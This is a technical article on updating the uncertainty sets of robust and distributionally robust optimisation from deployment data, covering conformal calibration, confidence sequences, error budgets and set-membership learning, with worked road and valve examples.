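# Updating the uncertainty sets of robust optimisation from new data during deployment

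## Robust optimisation and what it means to update an uncertainty set

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions whose results depend on quantities that are not yet known, such as travel times, demand or market returns. The decision-maker defines an uncertainty set of plausible values for these quantities, then picks the decision whose worst result over that set is the least bad. Much of the theory treats a single decision with a fixed set, but a deployed system often makes the same sort of decision every day. It can use observations that arrive between decisions to update the set and solve the problem again.

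Changing the uncertainty set can change the robust decision. Suppose a driver can take two roads to the airport. Road A takes between 20 and 50 minutes, and road B takes between 35 and 40. The worst case is 50 minutes on A and 40 on B, so the robust choice is B. This protection can make the trip longer, because A takes only 20 minutes on a clear morning. If the interval for A were 24 to 36 minutes, the robust choice would be A.

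### Worst outcomes and worst distributions

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, give the general form of the problem:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{z \in Z}\ \ell(x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $X$ the set of available decisions, $z$ the outcome, $Z$ the uncertainty set and $\ell(x,z)$ the loss. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, describe the problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an adversary then picks the worst costs for that decision. Often the uncertainty is in a constraint (for example, that a van must not exceed its load limit) rather than in the cost. The robust version then requires $f(u,x) \le 0$ for every $u$ in the uncertainty set.

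The shape of the uncertainty set affects how hard the robust problem is to solve. Fairbrother and colleagues note that every non-trivial combinatorial problem becomes NP-hard when the set is a plain list of past scenarios, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. In a budgeted set, each cost stays at its lower bound unless the adversary raises it, and the adversary has a limited budget for doing so. The robust problem then still has a fast algorithm if the original problem has one.

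Stochastic optimisation takes a different route. It assumes that the decision-maker knows the probability distribution $P$ of the outcome, and it minimises the average loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$. Kuhn and colleagues object that nobody knows $P$ exactly in most practical settings, and that the solution can be sensitive to errors in it. Robust optimisation needs no probabilities, but it gives a freak outcome the same standing as an everyday one so long as both lie in the set, and this can make it too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise:

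$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions, and the decision must do well on average under each of them. (Many writers say "uncertainty set" for both kinds, which does no harm where the difference is unimportant.)

Suppose that road A takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and that it jams with probability $p$. Its average time is $20 + 30p$. A driver who knows nothing about $p$ must plan for $p = 1$, which gives an average of 50 minutes, and so takes road B. If the driver knows from past records that $p$ is at most 0.4, the worst average on A is 32 minutes, and the driver takes A because B always takes at least 35. If the driver knows that $p$ is exactly 0.2, the ambiguity set has a single member and this is an ordinary stochastic optimisation problem, with an average of 26 minutes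 on A.

The size of the ambiguity set therefore determines where the problem lies between worst-case and stochastic optimisation. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the set contains every possible distribution, the problem is the same as guarding against the single worst scenario, because the worst distribution puts all its probability there. Kuhn and colleagues consider a set whose centre converges to the true distribution while its radius falls to zero. The robust problem then turns into the stochastic problem under the true distribution.

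### How forecasts and past errors supply the set

In many deployed systems, a machine-learning model supplies the centre of the uncertainty set. In the standard pipeline described in *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026), a model predicts the unknown quantities from observable features, and an optimiser then acts as if the prediction were correct. A common remedy is to surround the prediction with a set sized from the model's past errors. *Predict-then-Calibrate* (2023) uses one procedure to make the forecast and a separate one to size a box or an ellipsoid around it.

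Conformal calibration is a widely used way to choose the size of an uncertainty set. Its simplest version, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out for a single number, has four steps.

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the past data.
2. Run the model on the other part, which played no role in the fitting, and record the size of each error.
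3. Sort these $n$ errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses.
4. For a new case, take the forecast plus and minus the radius.

With 99 past errors and a target of 90 per cent, the radius is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking of old and new errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of taking one of the first 90 places and falling within the radius. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 6 minutes. If the model forecasts 30 minutes for road A, the set runs from 24 to 36 minutes and the driver takes A. If the forecast is 44 minutes, the set runs from 38 to 50 and the driver takes B.

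Coverage here is the probability that the set contains the next outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, put it between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, provided that no two errors tie. The lower bound holds even with ties, and for any model, because a bad model makes larger errors and so gets a larger radius. With fewer than nine past errors, the rule for 90 per cent coverage points to a position beyond the end of the list, and only an infinite radius would satisfy it. The system therefore needs a set from another source for its first days.

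The guarantee is also an average over cases. *Predict-then-Calibrate* leaves coverage for each individual case to future work. A set that contains the outcome on 98 per cent of weekdays and 70 per cent of weekend days has 90 per cent coverage over the week. The guarantee also averages over the draw of past errors. With 99 past errors, coverage varies from one draw to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90 per cent. A set calibrated for road A alone gives no guarantee for road B. To cover both roads at once, the system can record the larger of the two errors each day and calibrate on that.

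When a system has no forecasting model, only a sample of past outcomes, uncertainty sets can be built from hypothesis tests, as *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) shows. A hypothesis test rejects a proposed distribution when it fits the data too badly. The method collects all the distributions that the test does not reject. This collection contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the sample. For each weighted sum of the uncertain quantities, the method then finds a level that the sum stays below with probability $1-\epsilon$, even under the worst distribution in the collection. The levels for all possible weights together define a convex uncertainty set.

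The construction has two separate error rates. The rate $\alpha$ is the risk that the sample was misleading, and $\epsilon$ is the risk that an outcome breaks the constraint even though the sample was sound. The choice of test determines the shape of the set. Pearson's chi-squared test suits a known, finite list of outcomes, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits quantities that vary independently of each other. In one example, the possible outcomes are the eight corners of an octagon. Without data, only the whole octagon gives the guarantee, but as the sample grows, the set shrinks to a much smaller region inside it. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that if the builder divides the permitted risk among several constraints after looking at the sample, the guarantee can hold with probability much less than $1-\alpha$, unless the construction covers all values of $\epsilon$ at once. This warning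 matters for any system that tunes itself.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

An ambiguity set with a radius requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a mass that someone has to move: it is the least average distance that the mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In symbols, for a finite number of outcomes,

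$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{u,v} \pi(u,v)\,|u-v|,$$

where $\pi(u,v)$ is the mass that goes from outcome $u$ to outcome $v$.

Suppose the records show that road A takes 20 minutes on the 80 per cent of mornings when it is clear and 50 minutes on the 20 per cent when it is jammed. A distribution with jams on 30 per cent of mornings is 3 minutes away, because one tenth of the mass has to move 30 minutes, from 20 to 50. If jams instead stay as frequent but the jammed trip takes 60 minutes, one fifth of the mass moves by 10 minutes and the distance is 2 minutes.

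Wang and Stellato (2026), in *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression*, explain the radius as a transport budget. A set of radius 3 around the records contains every distribution that can be reached by moving mass within that budget, including both of these alternatives. The recorded average is 26 minutes, and a budget of 3 minutes can raise it by at most 3 minutes, so no distribution in the set has an average above 29.

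The set allows for the 60-minute jam even though it appears nowhere in the records. Some other measures of the difference between distributions exclude unrecorded outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Wang, Becker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* that a set defined by this divergence around observed data cannot contain any continuous distribution, however large its radius.

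### Decide, observe, redraw, solve again

Aigner and colleagues describe updating as a loop. Before the first round there are no data, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the possible scenarios. In each round the system solves the min-max problem for the current set, acts on the solution, observes what happened, and recomputes the set's centre and radius for the next round. They have in mind recurring planning problems, such as ambulance planning or assigning landing slots at an airport. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks, and so does what they call the cost of protection. Wang and Stellato count only a few works that adapt ambiguity sets in this way; most construct the set once.

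An uncertainty set that nobody updates can be too cautious or out of date. The driver who keeps the interval "20 to 50 minutes" takes road B every morning, and if A actually averages 26 minutes, that caution adds at least nine minutes to each trip. Suppose instead that the driver had narrowed the interval to 24 to 36 minutes and settled on A before roadworks pushed the time on A to 55. The optimiser still returns a worst case of 36 minutes, and nothing in its calculation reveals the error. An outdated set is the more serious fault because it gives a false guarantee, while excess caution wastes time or money. Updating is also risky, because a system that narrows its set after a lucky run of clear mornings can exclude the true travel time that the old, wide set contained.

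### Three meanings of "safe"

Whether an update is safe depends on what the word means, and the literature uses it for three different properties.

Aigner and colleagues require time-uniform coverage, meaning that the true distribution lies in every set of the sequence with a single specified probability for the whole run. This is much stricter than 95 per cent coverage on each day separately, because the daily failure probabilities can add up over a hundred days. Aigner and colleagues therefore reduce the permitted failure probability from round to round, fast enough to keep the total under a fixed limit.

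Conformal calibration produces sets that cover the next outcome at a stated rate, which is different from covering the true distribution. A daily system with 90 per cent coverage should miss about three times a month when it is working as designed. Covering the true distribution would not remove these misses, because a driver who knows that road A jams on one morning in five still cannot tell whether it will jam tomorrow.

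Most users care about a third property, which is whether the decision keeps its constraint or cost bound. Bertsimas and colleagues show that a constraint can hold 95 per cent of the time even when the set contains fewer than 95 per cent of the outcomes, because many outcomes outside the set do not violate the constraint. Suppose a route has 100 segments, and a separate fair coin toss decides whether each one takes one minute more or one minute less than forecast. Let the uncertainty set be a ball of radius 2.45 around the forecast. Every actual outcome lies at distance 10 from the forecast (the square root of 100), so the set's coverage is zero. The worst total delay within the ball is 24.5 minutes, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the real delay exceeds that on at most one day in twenty. An auditor who checked only coverage would reject this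 system even though it keeps its constraint at least 95 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat high coverage as a sufficient condition that is often needlessly restrictive, and they shape their sets by the quality of the resulting decisions.

Cost bounds also need careful reading because they may apply only to the average. With a suitable radius, Wang and Stellato guarantee, with a stated probability, that the true average cost of a decision is at most the worst-case value the optimiser computed. In the road example, that value is 29 minutes, which is a valid bound on the average even though the trip takes 50 minutes one morning in five.

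### Where the data come from

Each of these guarantees also depends on the source of the data. In the simplest case the source does not change, and Bertsimas and colleagues, Aigner and colleagues, and Wang and Stellato all assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Conformal calibration needs only the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that the data would be equally probable in any other order. Under either assumption, an observation from last year is as informative as one from yesterday, and the radius can shrink as data accumulate.

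Drift is a change in the source that would have happened whatever the system decided, such as the roadworks on road A. After such a change, past errors are a less reliable guide to the next error. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a lower bound of $1-\alpha-\eta$ on coverage for such data, where $\eta$ is a slack term. A target of 90 per cent with a slack of 0.05 therefore guarantees only 85 per cent coverage.

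The system can also change the source of its data. A navigation service that recommends road A to thousands of drivers, because its set for A looks favourable, lengthens the journey on A. This is a self-caused shift, also called a performative or decision-dependent shift. Much work on uncertainty sets leaves it out. Wang and colleagues, for instance, consider cases where an investor's portfolio has no effect on future market returns. That assumption is reasonable for a small investor but doubtful for a fund large enough to move prices. It is wrong for the navigation service, and collecting more data does not fix it, because the new travel times describe traffic under the service's current policy (its rule for assigning drivers to roads), which the next update of the set may change.

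## Shrinking the set when the source of data stays the same

If the source of the data never changes, the ambiguity set can keep shrinking for as long as the system runs, and the builder has to choose how fast to shrink it.

### Three sets around the observed frequencies

Aigner and colleagues consider outcomes that fall into $K$ scenarios. A distribution is then a list $p$ of $K$ probabilities that add up to one, and the collection of all such lists is the probability simplex. After $t$ observations, the uncertainty set is centred on the observed frequencies $\hat p_t$. Its radius should be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution $p^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the error permitted in that round. Aigner and colleagues offer three shapes for the set.

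Confidence intervals give each scenario $k$ its own range of probabilities,

$$\hat p_{k,t} \pm \frac{z_{\delta_t/2}}{2\sqrt{t}},$$

where $z_{\delta_t/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta_t/2$. The set contains every distribution whose $K$ probabilities all lie in their ranges. It adds only linear constraints to the optimisation problem, which keeps large problems manageable.

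The $\ell_2$ ball uses the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities:

$$\|p-\hat p_t\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln(2/\delta_t)}{t}}.$$

The kernel ball takes account of how similar the scenarios are:

$$\sqrt{(p-\hat p_t)^\top M\,(p-\hat p_t)} \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{t}}\left(2+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta_t)}\right).$$

Here $M$ is a table of similarities between scenarios, and no entry exceeds $C$. Aigner and colleagues run their experiments with a Gaussian kernel, which gives two scenarios at distance $r$ a similarity of $e^{-r^2/2}$. If the scenarios are travel times in minutes, moving a probability of 0.1 from 20 to 21 minutes counts as a distance of 0.09, and moving it from 20 to 50 minutes counts as 0.14. The ball therefore allows more probability to move between similar scenarios than between dissimilar ones. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the kernel distance levels off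 as the scenarios get further apart, so moving the same probability from 20 to 80 minutes also counts as 0.14.

### One error budget for the whole run

To obtain time-uniform coverage, Aigner and colleagues fix a total error $\delta$ for the whole run and divide it among the rounds:

$$\delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, round 1 gets an error of 0.061, round 2 gets 0.015 and round 100 gets 0.000006. The proof rests on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the event that a set misses the true distribution, this gives

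$$\Pr(p^* \notin \mathcal P_t \text{ for some } t)\ \le\ \delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3+\cdots\ =\ \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)\ =\ \delta,$$

because the series in brackets adds up to $\pi^2/6$. All the sets therefore contain $p^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument does not need the sets to be independent of each other. This is essential, since the set of round 100 and the set of round 101 share 100 observations. With the same probability, the true average cost of the robust decision never exceeds the worst-case value that the optimiser computed for it, in any round.

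The driver's problem has only two scenarios for road A, a clear trip of 20 minutes and a jammed trip of 50, and the driver hears on the radio each morning whether A has jammed. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the jam probability with half-width $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_t)/2t}$. After 20 mornings with 4 jams, the upper limit for the jam probability is 0.69 and the worst average time on A is 40.6 minutes, so the driver stays on road B, whose worst case is 40. After 25 mornings with 5 jams, the worst average on A is 39.4 minutes and the driver switches. If the share of jams stays at one in five, the worst average on A falls to 33.6 minutes after 100 mornings and 28.8 after 1,000, compared with a true average of 26.

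Other schedules also work if the errors have a finite sum and $\ln(1/\delta_t)/t$, on which all three radii depend, goes to zero. If the builder halves the permitted error every round, the sum is finite but $\ln(1/\delta_t)$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the set never shrinks to a point. If the system has a known lifetime of 1,000 rounds, the builder can give each round an error of $\delta/1000$. From round 25 onwards, this allows more error than the schedule of Aigner and colleagues. It makes the driver's interval about a quarter narrower at the end, but the guarantee expires after round 1,000.

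### How wide the sets are in practice

For ten scenarios and $\delta = 0.1$, the formulas give the sizes below. The rows marked "sharper", "identity" and "Hoeffding" are alternatives to the sets that Aigner and colleagues use.

| Set | 100 observations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ ball, radius | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| $\ell_2$ ball, sharper inequality | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.075 |
| Kernel ball, identity matrix | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
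| Interval, half-width | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Interval, Hoeffding | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.035 |

No two distributions in the simplex are more than 1.41 apart in straight-line distance. After 100 observations, the $\ell_2$ ball has a radius of 1.59, so it contains every distribution and the data do not yet help a system that uses it. The ball cannot exclude any distribution before the 133rd observation. The half-widths in the table apply to single scenarios, so they are not directly comparable with the radii, but even the farthest corner of the interval set after 100 observations is at most 0.71 from the centre.

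Most of the excess in the $\ell_2$ radius comes from a loose version of the inequality behind it. *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) gives Weissman's inequality in the form

$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p_t-p^*\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^K-2)\,e^{-t\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where the $\ell_1$ distance on the left is the sum of the absolute differences and is never smaller than the $\ell_2$ distance. Solving for $\varepsilon$ adds about $K\ln 2$ to the logarithm of $1/\delta_t$, whereas the formula of Aigner and colleagues multiplies that logarithm by $K$. The sharper version reduces the radius after 100 observations from 1.59 to 0.62, at no cost in coverage. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, derive tighter bounds still, with the largest gains when there are many scenarios. The kernel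 formula offers another route. If the builder treats all scenarios as equally dissimilar, $M$ is the identity matrix, $C$ is 1, and the kernel ball is an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball whose radius does not depend on the number of scenarios at all.

The confidence intervals look best in the table, and Aigner and colleagues prefer them in most of their experiments, but the guarantee behind them is weaker. It is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of large samples. Even there, the guaranteed coverage is lower than the formula suggests. *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Fitzpatrick and Scott, 1987), which introduced these intervals, proves a bound of $1-2\alpha$ for small values of the nominal error $\alpha$. Summed over the schedule, this points to an error of $2\delta$ for the whole run, or 20 per cent where the builder wanted 10.

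Wang (2008) computed the exact worst-case coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals for small samples in *Exact confidence coefficients of simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions*. With three scenarios, it was 87.8 per cent after 5 observations and 91.1 per cent after 100. These figures require only two of the three probabilities to lie in their intervals, so the coverage of all three can be no higher. The shortfall is serious for an updating system because the union bound adds up the error probabilities of all rounds, including early rounds where a large-sample guarantee does not apply.

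A builder can avoid the problem by using Hoeffding's inequality. Dividing $\delta_t$ equally among the ten scenarios gives intervals with half-widths of $\sqrt{\ln(20/\delta_t)/2t}$, which are valid at every sample size. They are 10 to 25 per cent wider than the normal intervals in the table, a small increase in exchange for a guarantee that holds from the first round.

### Convergence to the stochastic optimum

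Let $J^*$ be the lowest average cost achievable by a decision-maker who knew $p^*$, and let $\hat J_t$ be the optimal worst-case cost over the set $\mathcal P_t$. Aigner and colleagues prove that $\hat J_t$ converges to $J^*$ with probability 1 if the set of available decisions is closed and bounded. If the loss is also continuous in the decision, every limit point of the sequence of robust decisions is optimal under the true distribution.

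The proof squeezes the cost between two bounds. Let $G$ be the largest possible loss in absolute value and $x_t$ the robust decision for $\mathcal P_t$. Whenever the set contains $p^*$,

$$J^* \ \le\ \mathbb E_{p^*}[\ell(x_t,Z)] \ \le\ \hat J_t \ \le\ J^* + G\max_{p\in\mathcal P_t}\|p-p^*\|_1.$$

The first inequality holds because no decision can do better than the optimum, and the second because the worst average over the set is at least the average under $p^*$. The third uses the decision that is optimal under $p^*$. Its average cost under any other member of the set differs from $J^*$ by at most $G$ times the distance between the two distributions, and the robust optimum is at most the worst of these averages. The errors $\delta_t$ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, only finitely many sets fail to contain $p^*$. Since the radius goes to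 zero, the two ends of the chain converge to the same value.

Convergence is poor evidence that a system is safe, because a system with no protection also converges. Aigner and colleagues compare their method with one that uses the observed frequencies as the true probabilities in each round, which is equivalent to setting the radius to zero. Its decisions reach the same limit, but it has no guarantee before then. An auditor therefore needs to see the radius schedule and the coverage proof as well as a flattening cost curve.

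### Continuous outcomes and the effect of dimension

Many uncertain quantities, such as the demand for ten products, do not come from a short list of scenarios. A Wasserstein ball can handle them, but the radius shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of quantities. In the result that Wang and Stellato use for the distance of order 1 (the average transport distance), the radius for $n$ observations of $d$ quantities is of the order

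$$\varepsilon \sim \left(\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}\right)^{\min(1/d,\,1/2)},$$

where $\beta$ is the error permitted for that round. They also choose errors with a finite sum, which gives the same squeeze towards the stochastic optimum.

With one or two quantities, the exponent is 1/2, and halving the radius takes about four times the data. With ten quantities, the exponent is 1/10, and halving the radius takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times the data, even before allowing for the falling $\beta$. A system with 1,000 observations that collects one more each day would need another 2,800 years to halve the radius. A better proof would not reduce this much, because data points in ten dimensions are so sparse that a continuous distribution and a sample from it remain far apart until the sample is enormous.

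The result also requires a light-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are so rare that $\mathbb E[\exp(\|u\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded quantities meet this condition, but the lognormal distribution, a common model for incomes and insurance claims, does not. The formula omits constants that depend on the unknown tail, so the builder can use it to decide how the radius should shrink but not what radius to start from.

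A decision may depend on much less than the whole distribution. If the cost is a weighted sum of the ten demands, only their averages matter, and estimates of those averages become more precise at the square-root rate in any dimension. When many quantities are uncertain, it therefore helps to build the set around the features of the distribution that affect the cost.

### Confidence sequences

The union bound is simple, but it treats each round's failure as a new risk, although a set that contains the truth today will very probably contain it tomorrow. Confidence sequences exploit this overlap. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) separates them from ordinary confidence intervals by the position of the words "for every $t$". For an unknown quantity $\theta$, an ordinary interval guarantees that

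$$\text{for every } t:\quad \Pr(\theta\in C_t)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

whereas a confidence sequence guarantees that

$$\Pr(\text{for every } t:\ \theta\in C_t)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about running averages, implies that the error of an average will repeatedly exceed any fixed number of standard errors as data accumulate. If a system recomputes an ordinary 95 per cent interval every day, the interval will therefore exclude the true value at some point with probability 1.

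A confidence sequence remains valid at a data-dependent stopping time, which is a moment chosen by looking at the data. Such moments are common in systems that update. Suppose the driver switches to road A on the first morning when its worst average falls below 40 minutes. This rule selects a morning when the records favour A, so a guarantee for a morning fixed in advance does not cover the choice.

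*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs confidence sequences that hold at every sample size and whose widths go to zero. The widths can shrink almost like $\sqrt{\ln\ln t/t}$, against $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ for the schedule of Aigner and colleagues. One of the paper's bounds also adapts to the variance in the data, which matters for rare scenarios because the intervals in the table above all assume the largest possible variance, 1/4. A scenario with a probability of 1 per cent has a variance of about 0.01, so with plenty of data its interval could be about a fifth as wide.

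A builder can get part of the gain with the union bound alone by recomputing the set only when the number of observations has doubled. With ten scenarios and Hoeffding intervals, such a system has computed 14 sets after 8,192 observations. Its intervals then have a half-width of 0.026, compared with 0.038 for a system that recomputes the set every round, and they are still slightly narrower just before the next doubling. Updating less often also saves computing time. With few observations, the advantage in width can disappear between doublings. The set computed at 64 observations has a half-width of 0.28, while the system that updates every round has reached 0.25 by observation 127.

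For some problems, such as estimating a treatment's effect from observational records, finite-sample guarantees are typically impossible. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces a large-sample version of confidence sequences for these cases. It suits someone who must rely on a normal approximation but will check the result repeatedly, though the early rounds again lack a firm guarantee.

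### Keeping the running intersection

If the true distribution lies in every set, it also lies in their intersection. A system with time-uniform coverage can therefore replace $\mathcal P_t$ with $\mathcal P_1\cap\dots\cap\mathcal P_t$ in round $t$ and keep the same coverage probability $1-\delta$. The intersection is never larger than the latest set, and the worst-case cost over it never rises from one round to the next.

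The intersection of intervals is easy to track, because it runs from the highest lower limit so far to the lowest upper limit so far. If a scenario has a frequency of 0.20 after 1,000 observations, its Hoeffding interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30. If the frequency is 0.25 after 2,000 observations, the new interval runs from 0.18 to 0.32, and the intersection runs from 0.18 to 0.30. Balls are harder, because the intersection of two balls is not a ball, so the optimiser has to keep a growing list of constraints.

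Intersecting the sets is valid only if they are all meant to contain the same fixed quantity and have time-uniform coverage. Conformal calibration instead produces sets meant to contain the next outcome, which differs every day. An interval of 24 to 36 minutes for Monday and one of 38 to 50 minutes for Tuesday can both be valid, but their intersection is empty.

When the target is fixed, an empty intersection suggests that an assumption is false. Suppose that the frequency in the example reaches 0.40 after 10,000 observations. The new interval starts at 0.365, above the old upper limit of 0.30, so no probability lies in both. If all the assumptions hold, this happens with probability at most $\delta$ over the system's lifetime. It is more likely that the source has changed, the observations depend on each other, or someone has recorded them wrongly. Where the sets rest on hard bounds rather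 than probabilities, as in the learning problem below, an empty intersection proves that an assumption is false, because otherwise the true value would lie in the intersection.

The system should check that the intersection is not empty before it solves the problem. A constraint that must hold for every member of an empty set holds automatically, so the optimiser could accept any decision as safe. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the set is still correct, because a small change in the source can leave the intersection non-empty but wrong. An intersection never widens, so the system has to discard it once the source changes.

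### Shrinking the set to make the problem solvable

Sometimes a system shrinks its set because no decision satisfies the constraint for every value in it. In an example from *Data-Driven Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Ren, Moreschini and colleagues, 2025), the decision $x$ must lie between 1 and 2, the uncertain quantity $\xi$ lies between 3 and 5, and the constraint is $x+\xi\le 5$. Even the smallest decision, $x=1$, satisfies the constraint only when $\xi$ is at most 4. Shrinking the set to values from 3 to 4 makes the problem solvable.

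Ren and colleagues' method first looks among the subsets for which a safe decision exists for the one that scores best on size and on the number of past samples it contains. It then finds the decision with the lowest objective value among those that are safe for this subset. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this approach risks violating the constraint.

This kind of shrinking excludes the value 4.5 only because the system cannot cope with it, and the value remains as probable as it was before the cut. If 2 of 10 past samples lie above 4, the decision will fail about one time in five. That estimate is probably too low, because the method chose the subset to contain as many of those same samples as possible, so the builder should count the exclusions on fresh data. The log of an updating system should record this kind of shrinking separately from shrinking based on evidence, so that readers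 can tell why the set became narrower.

### Learning a fixed parameter from self-chosen inputs

In all the examples with scenarios, the data do not depend on the system's decisions. A controller, however, learns how a machine responds only by operating it, and each input determines what it can learn from the next measurement. Set-membership estimation lets the controller learn this way without losing the guarantee. It assumes a hard bound on the noise and keeps every parameter value that could have produced the measurements.

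Take a controller that sets the opening $u$ of a valve. The pressure is $y=\theta u+w$, where $\theta$ is a fixed unknown number between 0 and 5 and the noise $w$ lies between −1 and 1. The pressure must never exceed 11, and the controller wants the widest opening it can get. A measurement $y$ at opening $u$ implies that

$$\frac{y-1}{u}\ \le\ \theta\ \le\ \frac{y+1}{u}.$$

1. At the start $\theta$ could be 5, so the safe limit is $5u+1\le 11$, and the controller opens the valve to 2.
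2. The true $\theta$ is 2 and the noise happens to be 0.4, so the pressure is 4.4. The measurement puts $\theta$ between 1.7 and 2.7, and the controller can open the valve to 3.7.
3. The noise is now −0.5 and the pressure 6.9. The measurement puts $\theta$ between 1.60 and 2.13, the intersection runs from 1.70 to 2.13, and the safe opening is 4.7.

If $\theta$ were known exactly, the limit would be 5. The controller chose each input based on earlier measurements, but the guarantee holds however it chooses, because the noise bound holds at every opening and so the true $\theta$ always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee doesn't rely on an average over samples, which a biased choice of inputs could distort. It does require $\theta$ to stay the same whatever the controller does.

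*Set-valued regression and cautious suboptimization* (Eising and Cortés, 2025) studies a more general version, in which the unknown cost function is a weighted sum of known functions, such as a constant, the coordinates and their squares, with unknown weights. In each round, the procedure picks the point with the lowest worst-case cost in a neighbourhood of the current point, measures the cost there and at a few points around it, and removes from the set of possible weights any that do not fit the new measurements. The worst-case cost at the chosen point is always an upper bound on the true cost there. This bound never rises from one round to the next, because the old point is still available and its worst-case cost over a smaller set cannot be higher.

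In the simulated example, the true cost was 1 at the optimum and 19 at the starting point. At the start, the upper bound was 21.7 and the best single estimate (by least squares) was 16.3. At the next point, the true cost was 13.5, the bound 16.7 and the estimate 11.4. A controller that relied on the estimate would have understated its cost both times. After the first measurements, the bound at the optimum was 136 because they were all taken far from it. The controller can establish that the optimum has a low cost only by approaching it in steps that already appear safe.

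Robust predictive control extends this reasoning to controllers that plan several steps ahead and re-plan after each step. Every plan must respect the limits for all parameters in the current set. Because each new set lies inside the old one, the previous plan remains safe after an update, so the controller can fall back on the rest of it, extended by one safe step at the end. Control engineers call this guarantee of always having a safe plan recursive feasibility, and it would fail if an update could enlarge the set.

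The guarantee depends entirely on the hard noise bound. If the real noise sometimes exceeds the bound, the set can exclude the true parameter without warning, at least until the intersection becomes empty. If the bound is too loose, the guarantee holds but the set stops shrinking too early. In the valve example, a builder who assumed noise of up to 2 when the true limit is 1 could never narrow $\theta$ to an interval narrower than $2/u$ at a fixed opening $u$, however long the system ran.

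### What the choice of data does to the speed of learning

One measurement leaves $\theta$ in an interval of width $2/u$, so a wider valve opening gives more information and a closed valve gives none. With several unknown weights, the measured points must also differ enough from one another. Eising and Cortés show that the set of possible weights is bounded only if the measurements are "sufficiently exciting", which means that they test every combination of the weights. Their procedure meets this condition by measuring at several points around the current one. They also consider adding a penalty for uncertainty, scaled by $\lambda$, to the cost of each candidate point. For a single set of measurements, this is equivalent to multiplying the margin for uncertainty by $1+2\lambda$. The penalty makes the current decision more cautious by favouring well-measured points, where there is less left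 to learn.

How fast the set shrinks also depends on the pattern of the noise. If the noise in the valve example is uniform between −1 and 1 and the opening stays at 1, the intersection after $n$ measurements has an average width of $4/(n+1)$, or 0.04 after 99. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around the average of the same data would be about 0.23 wide. The intersection is narrower because the noise regularly comes close to its limits, and each extreme value rules out parameters. When the noise seldom approaches its limits, the set shrinks much more slowly. In the extreme case, Eising and Cortés ran their procedure with the same noise values in every round. The upper bound remained valid but did not reach the true optimum, and the decisions settled slightly away from it. When they instead assume that the noise is drawn uniformly at random from its permitted set, the expected uncertainty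 falls to zero.

Sets built from frequencies need more care when the system chooses its own data, because the choice of when to stop collecting can bias the frequencies. Suppose the driver's radio breaks, so that only a trip on road A reveals whether A has jammed. The driver tries A once, stops using it if it jams, and otherwise tries it once more. If the true jam probability is 0.2, the recorded frequency is on average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.28.

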